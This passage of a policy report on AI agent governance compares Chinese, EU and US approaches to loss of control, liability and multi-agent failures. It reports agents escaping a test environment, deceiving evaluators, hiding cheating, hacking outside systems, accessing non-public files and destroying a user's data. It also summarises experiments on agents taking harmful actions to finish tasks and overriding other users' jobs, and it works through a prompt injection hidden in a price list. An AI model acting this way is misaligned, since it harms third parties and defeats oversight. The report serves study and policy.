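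This suggests asking people to approve fewer actions and enforcing more limits automatically. The purchasing agent's approver might see only new suppliers, substitute products and unusual prices, while the payment service rejects anything over the limit. This works only if the agent cannot get around the payment service, which is why the dispute over loss of control is relevant.

### Whether quotas, permissions and shutdown are enough

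Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe ways it could happen, from sudden to gradual. An AI system could quickly copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or people could slowly lose influence over decisions, as the Shenzhen guide warns could happen to judges. Chinese and American experts mostly argue about the sudden kind.

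According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts trust limits on an agent's resources and permissions, backed by the ability to shut it down, to prevent the worst outcomes, while many American experts worry that an agent could bypass those limits, for example by trading online, betting in prediction markets or buying resources on grey markets. Geopolitechs names no experts on either side, so this is one observer's impression of two large groups, and there are clear exceptions in both countries.

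The Chinese argument is strong where the agent cannot change a limit, such as the payment service's cap. But the owner has to find every way the agent can spend money. If the supplier offers 30 days' credit, the agent could order goods worth 50,000 yuan by message, and the company would owe the money without any request going through the payment service.

Shutdown also has limits, because someone has to notice the problem, have access to the switch and accept the disruption of using it. The purchasing agent's owner can easily stop buying toner for a day, but a hospital or a power company may hesitate to stop an agent its work depends on.

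### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity exercise, according to 央视新闻, which cites the first thematic brief of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, published on 21 September. The agents got past the isolation between their test environments and began communicating. They deceived the evaluators, tried to hide that they had cheated, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People had given them a goal but had not told them to take any of these steps.

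According to *越懂AI越害怕* (2026), a Huxiu commentary that cites an independent investigation from August, about 700 agents took part and were trying to get a high score. OpenAI wasn't the only company with such problems. Fang Yue (2026), writing in the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, points to incidents that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

The incident is direct evidence against the view that permissions alone are enough. The agents got around restrictions OpenAI had placed on them. They also gained access to computers outside the company that ran the exercise, which the Chinese argument assumes people can prevent. This can happen even if an agent doesn't want freedom or power. Renmin University professor Zeng Yi told CCTV News (央视新闻) that AI in such cases doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but uses unacceptable means to solve a problem.

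The incident doesn't show a permanent loss of human control. Hugging Face eventually defended itself, although Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said the company initially didn't know who was attacking. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes three grades of loss of control: deviation, bounded and strict. The July incident went beyond a small deviation, but the attack ended, so it falls short of the strict grade. The agents were also taking part in an exercise in attacking computer systems, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

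Zeng believes that strong guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most such incidents. He may be right, in which case the Chinese argument partly holds, because limits can work if companies build them well. But OpenAI is a leading AI developer and had a strong interest in containing its agents, and companies with less expertise would probably find that harder. Zeng also says that self-regulation is not enough and that neutral third parties should do more of the monitoring.

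A second case shows why a shutdown switch may come too late: people can't use it to respond to an intrusion they don't know about. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation, including files that weren't public. The Australian prime minister said OpenAI reported this only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

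Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a similar case in which a student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated environment. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer, and all the data there was lost, according to China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026). At the same conference in October, Xiao Yajun of Huawei said the biggest challenge was keeping agents within their limits.

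Wei Tao, a vice-president of Ant Group, was less worried about an agent's own aims. He called agents clever but naive, and said attackers could easily mislead them. He also said their limits are hard to specify because people instruct them in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. For example, "Use the test computer" leaves unclear whether an agent may use the student's own computer if that computer has a program it needs and the test computer doesn't.

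One speaker at the conference proposed four limits on agents. An agent could plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it could not change its ultimate goal, approve its own improvements, expand its resources, or expand its permissions. The limits on resources and permissions are close to the older argument about quotas. The limits on goals and self-improvement go further, because an owner can't tell from a quota whether an agent is still pursuing the right goal. China Youth Daily doesn't report how anyone would enforce the four limits.

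### Agents that break rules to finish a task

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The Chinese experiment presented ten models with dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, and eight of them misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. "Toxic proactivity" means that an agent takes harmful steps on its own initiative to remain useful.

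In each dilemma, the agent could choose among six actions, three acceptable and three harmful, while another model simulated the consequences. The researchers used 16 dilemmas and ran each one 25 times, for 400 runs per model. They counted a run as misaligned only if the agent ended it with the most serious harmful action:

misalignment rate = runs ending in that action ÷ all runs.

The rate ranged from 22 to 98 percent across the models. GPT-5 models did better than most, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen used less strategic deception than the standard versions, but more often took the harmful action directly.

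The researchers designed the test to provoke misbehaviour. They rewrote dilemmas until the conflict was sharp enough and chose high-pressure conditions for the main test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the dilemmas and simulated the consequences. It also had the highest rate of the models tested, and its dual role could have affected that result. A model may also recognise a simulated dilemma as artificial, which could make it behave better or worse than in real work.

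Stronger resistance from the simulated environment reduced misalignment, but most runs were still misaligned. The misalignment rate was 98.7 percent when the environment gave only mild warnings, 70.3 percent when it gave severe warnings, and 64.1 percent when it rejected the action outright.

That result is compatible with the case for hard limits, because the experiment measured what the agent chose to do, while a hard limit controls what it can achieve. A persistent agent may still look for another route around the limit, as OpenAI's agents did.

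The violation rate also depended on the stakes, rising from 70.3 percent when lives or major losses were at risk to 88.2 percent when the worst outcome was a minor fine. China's tiered governance supervises agents least in low-risk uses, where this experiment suggests they may break rules more often. Light supervision could still be sensible because each violation would do less harm, but many small violations by a widely used agent could add up to a large loss.

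### How Chinese official language has changed

Chinese officials were concerned about loss of control before the OpenAI incident. In 2025, TC260 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control to version 2.0 of its framework. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In Framework 3.0, TC260 refers to risks to human survival and supports work on common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

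In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, used stronger language, warning that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, and could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

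The essay matters because party members and officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the leadership's thinking. It also makes concern about extreme AI risk harder to describe as purely American. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slower development. The essay imposes no new duties on an agent's owner and doesn't repeal the government's adoption targets.

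Some people at American laboratories are now equally blunt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align highly advanced AI, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). His warning deserves weight because he was admitting a weakness in his own company's work two months after its agents had attacked another company, even though AI companies have some reason to present their products as extraordinarily powerful.

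The two governments have also discussed AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail, so it isn't clear whether the guardrails would cover agents used by companies.

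Chinese developers are working towards AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Under the four limits proposed at the October conference, a person would still have to approve each new version. This would be much harder than approving a routine purchase, because developers can't simply read what has changed inside a model.

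## Accountability: who answers when an agent causes harm

Even a well-supervised purchasing agent will sometimes place an unwanted order, and someone must bear the cost. Chinese documents on agents call for clear *zeren* (责任), which can mean a duty, a penalty from the state or a debt to an injured person. The English word "accountability" is just as broad, and a company can be accountable in one of these senses but not in another.

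### Records, penalties and compensation

Suppose the purchasing agent sends the mobile numbers of a supplier's sales staff to a stranger. Investigators will want the network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires the owner to keep. A regulator may order the owner to fix the fault and may impose a fine. Any fine goes to the state, so the sales staff get money only if they claim compensation from the owner.

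An owner can break the law by not keeping logs, even if the agent never harms anyone, and may still owe damages for harm despite having perfect logs. A fine doesn't compensate the people whose numbers leaked. But penalties and compensation both depend heavily on records, because without them regulators and judges can't easily tell whether the agent misread a message, the owner gave it too much access, or an attacker stole its credentials.

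### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI, its first set of rules for judges on the subject. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the opinion is a judicial policy document, which ranks below both legislation and a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but it carries considerable practical authority because it guides courts across the country in applying existing law.

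The court focused on deepfakes, false AI-generated statements about people, algorithmic price discrimination, self-driving cars and model training. It did not single out purchases by agents, so judges will have to apply its general rules to them.

Article 3, the most important of these rules, makes a person or company liable for harm involving AI only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. The injured party normally has to prove fault. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, however, a company that mishandles personal data must prove that it was not at fault, so the sales staff whose numbers leaked would have an easier case than most. The maker of a defective product is also an exception, and is liable even without fault.

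Judges decide whether someone was at fault by considering where and how people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and what risks it posed. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what it could technically have done, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm. A developer that offered no way to cap payments would therefore be in a weaker position than one whose customer had switched the cap off.

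Zhao reports that the court chose fault as the general rule because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. But a list of factors without weights gives each judge a lot of discretion. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in Guangming Daily that the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply in practice.

### Whether more autonomy means a stricter duty

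Autonomy is only one factor in Article 3. Neither the article nor the court's published account of the drafting contains a rule that developers owe a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems.

A judge could still reach that result. If the purchasing agent chooses suppliers and pays them without asking, its owner has fewer chances to catch a mistake, so it seems fair to expect more of the developer who designed it that way. But the developer could argue in its defence that the same autonomy made the agent's actions impossible to foresee. The first argument is stronger when the developer could easily have built in a confirmation step, because precautions that were technically possible also count under Article 3.

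The court's senior judges seem inclined to expect a lot of AI companies in general. According to People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper, members of its adjudication committee said companies must not take the profits without accepting the liability and judges should push developers and providers to take more responsibility for safety. They did not link either point to how autonomous a system is.

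### Who has to prove what

Under ordinary fault liability, the owner of the purchasing agent would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. This is hard when the developer holds the design documents and the records of how the agent reached its decision.

The court eased the problem most clearly in copyright cases. The copyright holder must first show that the AI produced the disputed work and that the work is substantially similar to the original. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works, China Youth Daily reports. These rules are for copyright, so the owner of a purchasing agent that causes harm can't simply rely on them.

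A more general rule may help the owner more. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would hurt the refusing party, according to Beijing News. Judges must also guide the parties on what evidence to produce, and should bring in technical experts where the case needs them.

But if the law punishes companies for withholding records but doesn't require them to keep detailed ones, a company may be safer in court with fewer records. A clear duty to log an agent's actions would remove that incentive.

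### Providers, platforms and free software

For harmful content, the court borrowed the "safe harbour" that already protects internet platforms. If a chatbot generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime, that person can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and their real identity. The provider becomes liable if it then fails to act promptly. A user who deliberately tricks the system into producing the statement is liable too.

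In *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), a court official explained that this rule exists because providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every output, but can act once someone has pointed out a problem. However, People's Court Daily reports that courts may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which a provider that knew or should have known of a user's infringement must act without waiting for a notice. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule.

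Notice works much less well for an agent's actions than for its statements. A provider can block a false statement after a complaint, but a user who reports an unwanted toner order has already paid for it. The rule covers harm to interests such as reputation and privacy, so a developer could not easily use it to avoid a claim over a bad purchase.

Under a separate protection for free software, courts may find developers not liable if they offer code modules free and open source and openly explain the modules' functions and security risks, People's Court Daily reports. This could protect a volunteer who wrote a plug-in for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Chinese authorities warned about in March. A cloud company that charges for a hosted version would have a weaker claim to this protection. Fang considers the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models unclear, and an agent built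 from dozens of free modules would raise the question of where those limits lie.

### Cars and other physical products

The court treats AI in a physical product differently. If a defect in a self-driving car injures someone, product liability law applies, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. According to Sun Haoliang of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, courts judge whether there was a defect by considering the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own, and how far the user could control it.

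Hangzhou Net reports that when a car only assists its driver, the driver, producer and seller may share liability for a crash caused by both a defect and the driver's fault. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV News that each pays according to its responsibility, or an equal share if a court can't determine how much each contributed. A producer or seller that exaggerates a car's self-driving ability can also be liable to the buyers it misled.

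The distinction exists because a car can kill someone, while generative AI mostly produces digital information. Agents don't fit this division well. An agent running on a company's server could shut off the heating in a building or send a chemical plant the wrong order. A phone with a preinstalled agent is a physical product, while the same agent on a server probably isn't, even if both make the same mistaken payment. The opinion doesn't make clear which rule should apply to the phone.

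### How Chinese documents divide the work

Chinese policies and standards mostly assign duties by role. The roles can overlap, since a company that builds an agent for its own use is both developer and deployer.

| Role | Main duties | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build in guardrails and keep the agent within its permissions | May 2026 Opinions |
| Service provider or platform | Publish fair rules and user agreements that define each side's responsibilities; act on notices about harmful content | May 2026 Opinions; Supreme People's Court opinion |
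| Deployer | Assess the risks, restrict access, monitor the agent and revoke its credentials when it retires | TC260's July 2026 guide |
| User | Set the scope of authorisation; answer for deliberately inducing harmful content | May 2026 Opinions; Supreme People's Court opinion |

Most of these duties are not directly enforceable, but they could matter in a lawsuit. If the purchasing agent's owner had ignored the advice on permissions in TC260's guide, the developer could cite the guide as evidence of what a careful owner does. The owner could likewise cite the Opinions against a developer that had built no guardrails.

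Dividing responsibility through user agreements allows for the different needs of a hospital and a stationery shop, but it also favours whoever writes the agreement. A small company that buys an agent online will probably have to accept the developer's terms, including any limit on compensation. Under China's Civil Code, though, a clause cannot excuse a party from paying for property loss it caused intentionally or through gross negligence.

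The Opinions propose exploring blockchain and similar technology to keep verifiable records of what agents do in key applications. The aim, in Geopolitechs' translation, is to prevent major risks from improper conduct. A blockchain makes an entry hard to alter later but doesn't ensure that it was accurate when recorded. For example, the purchasing agent could record a split order as two routine purchases, and the blockchain would preserve that false description.

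The Opinions do not specify which events to record or how long to keep the records. An identity code would help show which agent placed an order, but the owner would also need its own instructions to the agent, the price list the agent read, the agent's tool calls and any human approval. Some of this evidence may exist elsewhere. For example, the E-Commerce Law requires online marketplaces to keep transaction records for at least three years, so a purchase through a marketplace should leave a record that neither agent controls.

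### Logging and liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is more precise about logs, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to record relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and, if they find a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so its developer and owner would have none of these duties.

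The AI Act provides for penalties but gives injured people no right to compensation. They must seek it under other laws, chiefly the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software, so a manufacturer that took reasonable care can still be liable for a defective agent. This is the clearest difference from the Chinese opinion, under which fault remains the general rule for software.

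The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Courts assessing a defect consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, which is close to the Chinese court's approach to physical products.

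Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money spent on an unwanted order.

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the people the first leaves out. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Critics argued that companies already had to adapt to the AI Act and the product rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to the differing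 laws of the EU's 27 member states.

### American tort and state law

The United States has no nationwide liability standard for AI, and courts apply each state's existing law case by case. Zhao cites a California jury that in March 2026 found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. Such a decision can influence the whole industry, but companies learn the standard only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

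California has gone further on autonomy than the Chinese court's text. Since January 2026, a state law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't raise the duty of care, and defendants can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the loss.

American law is also fairly clear that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it, since nearly every state has adopted a uniform law allowing this. A company that later wants its money back from the developer often has a harder time, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Whether it can recover the money usually depends on the software contract.

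### The 4,800-yuan order

Suppose someone hides text in a supplier's price list instructing purchasing agents to replace all their toner with a new model. The purchasing agent orders 12 cartridges at 400 yuan each. The total of 4,800 yuan is under the 5,000 yuan limit, so the payment service transfers the money. The cartridges arrive and don't fit any of the company's printers.

| Question | Chinese law | EU law |
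|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the owner? | Probably yes, under the E-Commerce Law | Probably yes, under national contract law |
| Can the owner cancel if the supplier hid the instruction? | Yes, for fraud, if the owner can prove it | Generally yes, for fraud, under national law |
| Can the owner cancel if an outsider hid it and the supplier was unaware? | **Unsettled** | **Unsettled**, and it may differ by country |
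| Must the developer pay without having been at fault? | Probably not, because the agent is software without a physical product | Not under the Product Liability Directive |
| Must the developer pay if it was careless? | Possibly, but the standard of care is **unsettled** | Possibly, under the contract or national law; the standard is **unsettled** |

The owner bears the loss first. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract that a company makes through an automatic information system binds the company. AI is not a legal person, so the owner can't pass the debt to the agent. The owner also can't easily claim that the agent lacked authority, since the order was within the limit the owner had chosen. German law leads to a similar result, because the Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that an automated declaration comes from the person who uses the computer system, not from the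 system.

If the supplier planted the instruction, the owner can ask a Chinese court to revoke the contract for fraud and order a refund. If an outsider planted it, the owner can do so only if the supplier knew or should have known about it. That could depend on records, such as earlier complaints from other customers about the same price list.

The case is hardest when the supplier is innocent. The Civil Code also allows a party to revoke a contract made under a serious misunderstanding, normally within 90 days of discovering it. But the owner misunderstood nothing, because no employee read the price list. The owner could argue that the agent's error should count as the owner's, just as the agent's order does. The supplier could reply that it filled a normal order from a verified agent and should not pay for another company's weak security. That argument seems fairer if the supplier could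 not have noticed the problem, but it is weaker if the altered price list was on the supplier's poorly protected website.

The owner may then turn to the developer, starting with their contract. If the terms don't exclude the claim, the owner could argue that the developer knew about prompt injection and did too little to prevent it. No developer can block every attack, so this attack's success doesn't prove carelessness. A court would have to decide which defences a careful developer should have provided in 2026, such as asking for approval before the agent buys an unfamiliar product. There is little guidance on this yet.

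A Chinese court could also reduce any compensation if the developer had offered that approval step and the owner had turned it off. For example, if the court found the owner 40 percent responsible for the loss, the developer would pay at most 2,880 of the 4,800 yuan. The person who wrote the instruction should owe the full amount, but the owner may never find them.

In the EU, the product directive would not help the owner, because a company cannot claim under it and the loss is purely financial. A private homeowner, by contrast, could claim for the damage if a hidden instruction made a household agent turn off the heating in January and the pipes burst, provided the agent's weak security made it defective. The attacker's part would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the homeowner.

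Few companies would pay an expert to examine a language model over a loss of 4,800 yuan. The owner would probably ask the supplier to take the cartridges back, and accept the loss if the supplier refused. It would be better to settle in advance, by contract, who bears such losses. For instance, the developer could agree to refund orders caused by prompt injection, up to a fixed amount, as long as the owner keeps the approval step on and saves the files the agent reads.

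## Risks among many agents

The 4,800-yuan toner order went wrong because someone hid an instruction in a price list. When several agents deal with one another, a company can also lose money without an attacker or any agent breaking its rules. China's guidance deals mainly with attacks and with faults that begin in one agent. Experiments published in autumn 2026 found that groups of agents with no bad member often do much worse than one agent handling the same work.

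### How groups of agents fail

Impersonation is the simplest risk, and identity codes and credentials exist largely to prevent it. They don't help once an attacker controls the supplier's real agent. That agent can then send a bad instruction to the purchasing agent, which can pass it on to the accounting software.

Permissions can also spread as agents hand tasks on. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a price-comparison agent for help and passes along its payment credential, which isn't needed to compare prices. If that agent hands part of the work and the credential to another agent, a company the owner has never heard of may be able to spend the owner's money.

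Cascading failures can spread across a whole market. For example, if a supplier's agent wrongly reports that a maker has discontinued a cartridge, purchasing agents at 50 companies might buy up the remaining stock, and other suppliers' agents might raise their prices because the cartridge looks scarce. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, warned in Economic Daily that as agents enter manufacturing, finance and energy, a single weakness could quickly set off chain reactions across networks and industries.

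Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. Two suppliers' agents might both learn, without exchanging any messages, that they earn more if neither sells below 400 yuan a cartridge. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids companies to use algorithms for monopolistic conduct, but a case is hard to prove if nobody agreed to anything.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when no single agent causes the harm. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. With each of five models, groups left some of this capacity unused. They did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, agents picked each service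 at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the loss came from agents in the same group making the same choice at once.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a traffic experiment, found a similar effect when agents received the same forecast about other drivers. Journeys averaged less than an hour for 129 of the 240 human participants and for none of the agents. Avoiding a road that everyone else is about to take makes sense for one driver, but it fails when every driver runs on the same model and reasons the same way. Purchasing agents from one popular developer could all choose the same supplier for the same reason.

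### Four agents that follow their rules

Suppose the purchasing agent needs ten cartridges. Supplier A's agent quotes 3,800 yuan and supplier B's quotes 4,100. The company pays through a payment agent.

| Agent | Its rule |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Spend at most 5,000 yuan per order; if a supplier hasn't confirmed within an hour, order from the next cheapest |
| Supplier A's and supplier B's agents | Confirm and ship as soon as the payment arrives |
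| Payment agent | Reject payments above 5,000 yuan; hold any payment for up to two hours if the risk of fraud looks high |

At nine o'clock the purchasing agent orders from supplier A. Fraud reports are unusually high that morning, so the payment agent holds the money. At ten o'clock the purchasing agent still has no confirmation, so it orders from supplier B. The payment agent holds that payment too, then finds nothing wrong with either and releases both. The company receives 20 cartridges and pays 7,900 yuan.

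Each payment was below the limit, every identity was genuine, and no message contained a hidden instruction. The purchasing agent had no information about the hold on the first payment, and the payment agent had no information showing that both orders were for the same toner.

A daily cap of 5,000 yuan would have blocked the second payment, but it would also block an urgent purchase later that day. It would be better to have the payment agent report the hold, or to require the purchasing agent to cancel the first order before placing another. If 1,000 companies used the same purchasing agent that morning, suppliers could receive orders for 20,000 cartridges from customers who needed 10,000.

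### TC260's draft on interaction between agents

On 29 July 2026, TC260 published a draft practice guide on security when agents deal with each other and with outside tools. According to USITO (2026), the guide is for companies that provide agent services or tools, so it would apply to the purchasing agent's developer and the payment service rather than to the owner. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists six areas that the draft covers. The table illustrates each area with an example from the toner purchase, and the examples are not TC260's wording.

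| Area | What a safeguard could prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity authentication | An impostor collects the payment | An attacker controls the supplier's real agent |
| Access control | The price-comparison agent uses the payment credential | An agent with proper permission buys the wrong toner |
| Secure communications | An outsider changes a quotation on its way | The supplier's agent sends a wrong quotation itself |
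| Registration and discovery | An unregistered agent appears in search results | A registered supplier has poor security |
| Tool invocation | An unauthorised agent calls the payment service | Two authorised calls pay for the same need |
| Risk management | One agent's error spreads before anyone notices | Every agent looks normal when checked separately |

MLex also lists identity spoofing, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations" among several agents as risks that TC260 wants to reduce. In a cascading hallucination, one model invents a fact and other agents treat it as true and build on it, as with the discontinued cartridge. TC260's concerns therefore include mistakes that spread among agents that aren't malicious, as well as intruders. The double order isn't a hallucination, though, because everything the agents told each other was true. Of the six areas, only risk management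 could plausibly cover it.

TC260 took comments for two weeks, until 12 August. The Digital Policy Alert (2026) timeline ends with the close of the consultation and lists no final version, so companies should treat the text as a draft.

The draft echoes the planned mandatory standard on agent applications, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. That standard is to cover agent products and services for the public. When the state approved the project in July, the People's Posts and Telecommunications News listed four growing threats: leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intent. All four can happen with a single agent, and the newspaper mentioned no risk specific to groups of agents.

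### Collective failure in Framework 3.0

TC260 describes collective failure in Framework 3.0, but the main list of risks includes it under robots and other embodied AI. The examples are smart warehouses, connected vehicles, groups of unmanned machines and production lines. One machine may go out of control, a protocol for cooperation may have a flaw, or new behaviour may emerge from the group. Malicious members and cascading faults can then turn one machine's problem into a failure of the whole system.

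The four classes of risk for software agents include nothing comparable, although none of these causes requires a physical body. The double toner order came from a gap in how four programs worked together. TC260 may have listed the risk under robots because colliding vehicles can injure people, but software agents can act faster and in much larger numbers.

Guidance on groups of software agents would fit in Appendix 2, the framework for managing agents' risks. But even if it appears there, a company that uses the main list to decide what to test would find group failure only under a heading about robots.

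The June 2026 industry guide by Xinhuanet, CAICT and others is more direct. According to Xinhuanet's report, it names loss of control in cooperation among agents as a new risk, and calls for agents to authenticate each other and for someone to monitor the group's behaviour. Monitoring the group is the right kind of measure for the double order, because only someone who can see both orders and the stock list can spot the mistake. But the guide is voluntary and covers assistant agents, and one company can rarely monitor another company's agents.

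The Wuzhen convention partly addresses that problem. Its founders promise to share information on risks and build a mechanism for handling them jointly, Science and Technology Daily reports. Wu Hequan, the engineer who has warned that agents are harder to vet than apps, also wants a platform to monitor agents in general for security problems. It could detect that thousands of agents had started placing double orders, but it would raise the same privacy concerns as a central registry.

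AI Safety in China reports that TC260's researchers want one standard on secure connections between agents and another on secure cooperation among them. Separate standards make sense because agents can be securely connected and still cooperate badly. Even the priority standards may not appear until 2028, according to the researchers' timetable.

### Teams in which nobody takes charge of safety

A standard on cooperation among agents would need evidence about why groups of them fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager agent divided a programming task among eight coder agents, which could not message each other.

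One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the safety goal had to treat at least 27:

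average cost ≥ (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = 1,445 dollars.

No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up. They ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

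The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender from a set of articles. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task, to predict how safe a team will be.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders concentrated on their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a danger they had found.

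To measure this, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 0.039:

share explained = (0.241 − 0.039) ÷ 0.241 ≈ 84%.

This is good evidence of the cause, but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

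Neither group chats nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by about 32 points over the ordinary team. It was less effective on the recommender with Opus 4.6, where the team still scored 8 points below the single agent.

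The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its two goals were designed to conflict, which probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in routine work. The remedy is still easy to try. A company with separate agents for stock, purchasing and accounts could have one of them check each purchase from start to finish and give it the power to stop an order. That agent could have compared the open orders with the stock list and cancelled the second order.

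### Agents that serve different people

A company that owns the whole team of agents can easily appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies the harder case, in which each agent serves a different person and all of them draw on the same limited resource. It compares teams of agents that can message each other against a single coordinator agent that serves everyone, with each of 77 scenarios usually run 20 times per arrangement. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.

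| What people shared | Team's result | Coordinator's result | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes before a release | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A common order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions |
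| A group food order, restaurant booking or trip | Met a particular user's request about half as often as the coordinator | About twice the team's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

In the budget scenarios, many agents in larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so judging runs only by total score would have rewarded it.

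In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did worse when they could message each other directly, succeeding in 69.5 percent of cases compared with 81 percent when they could not. Teams without direct messaging still shared patients' notes and the calendar, which may have given them enough information. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients the same day, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95.3 percent of cases and beat the coordinator.

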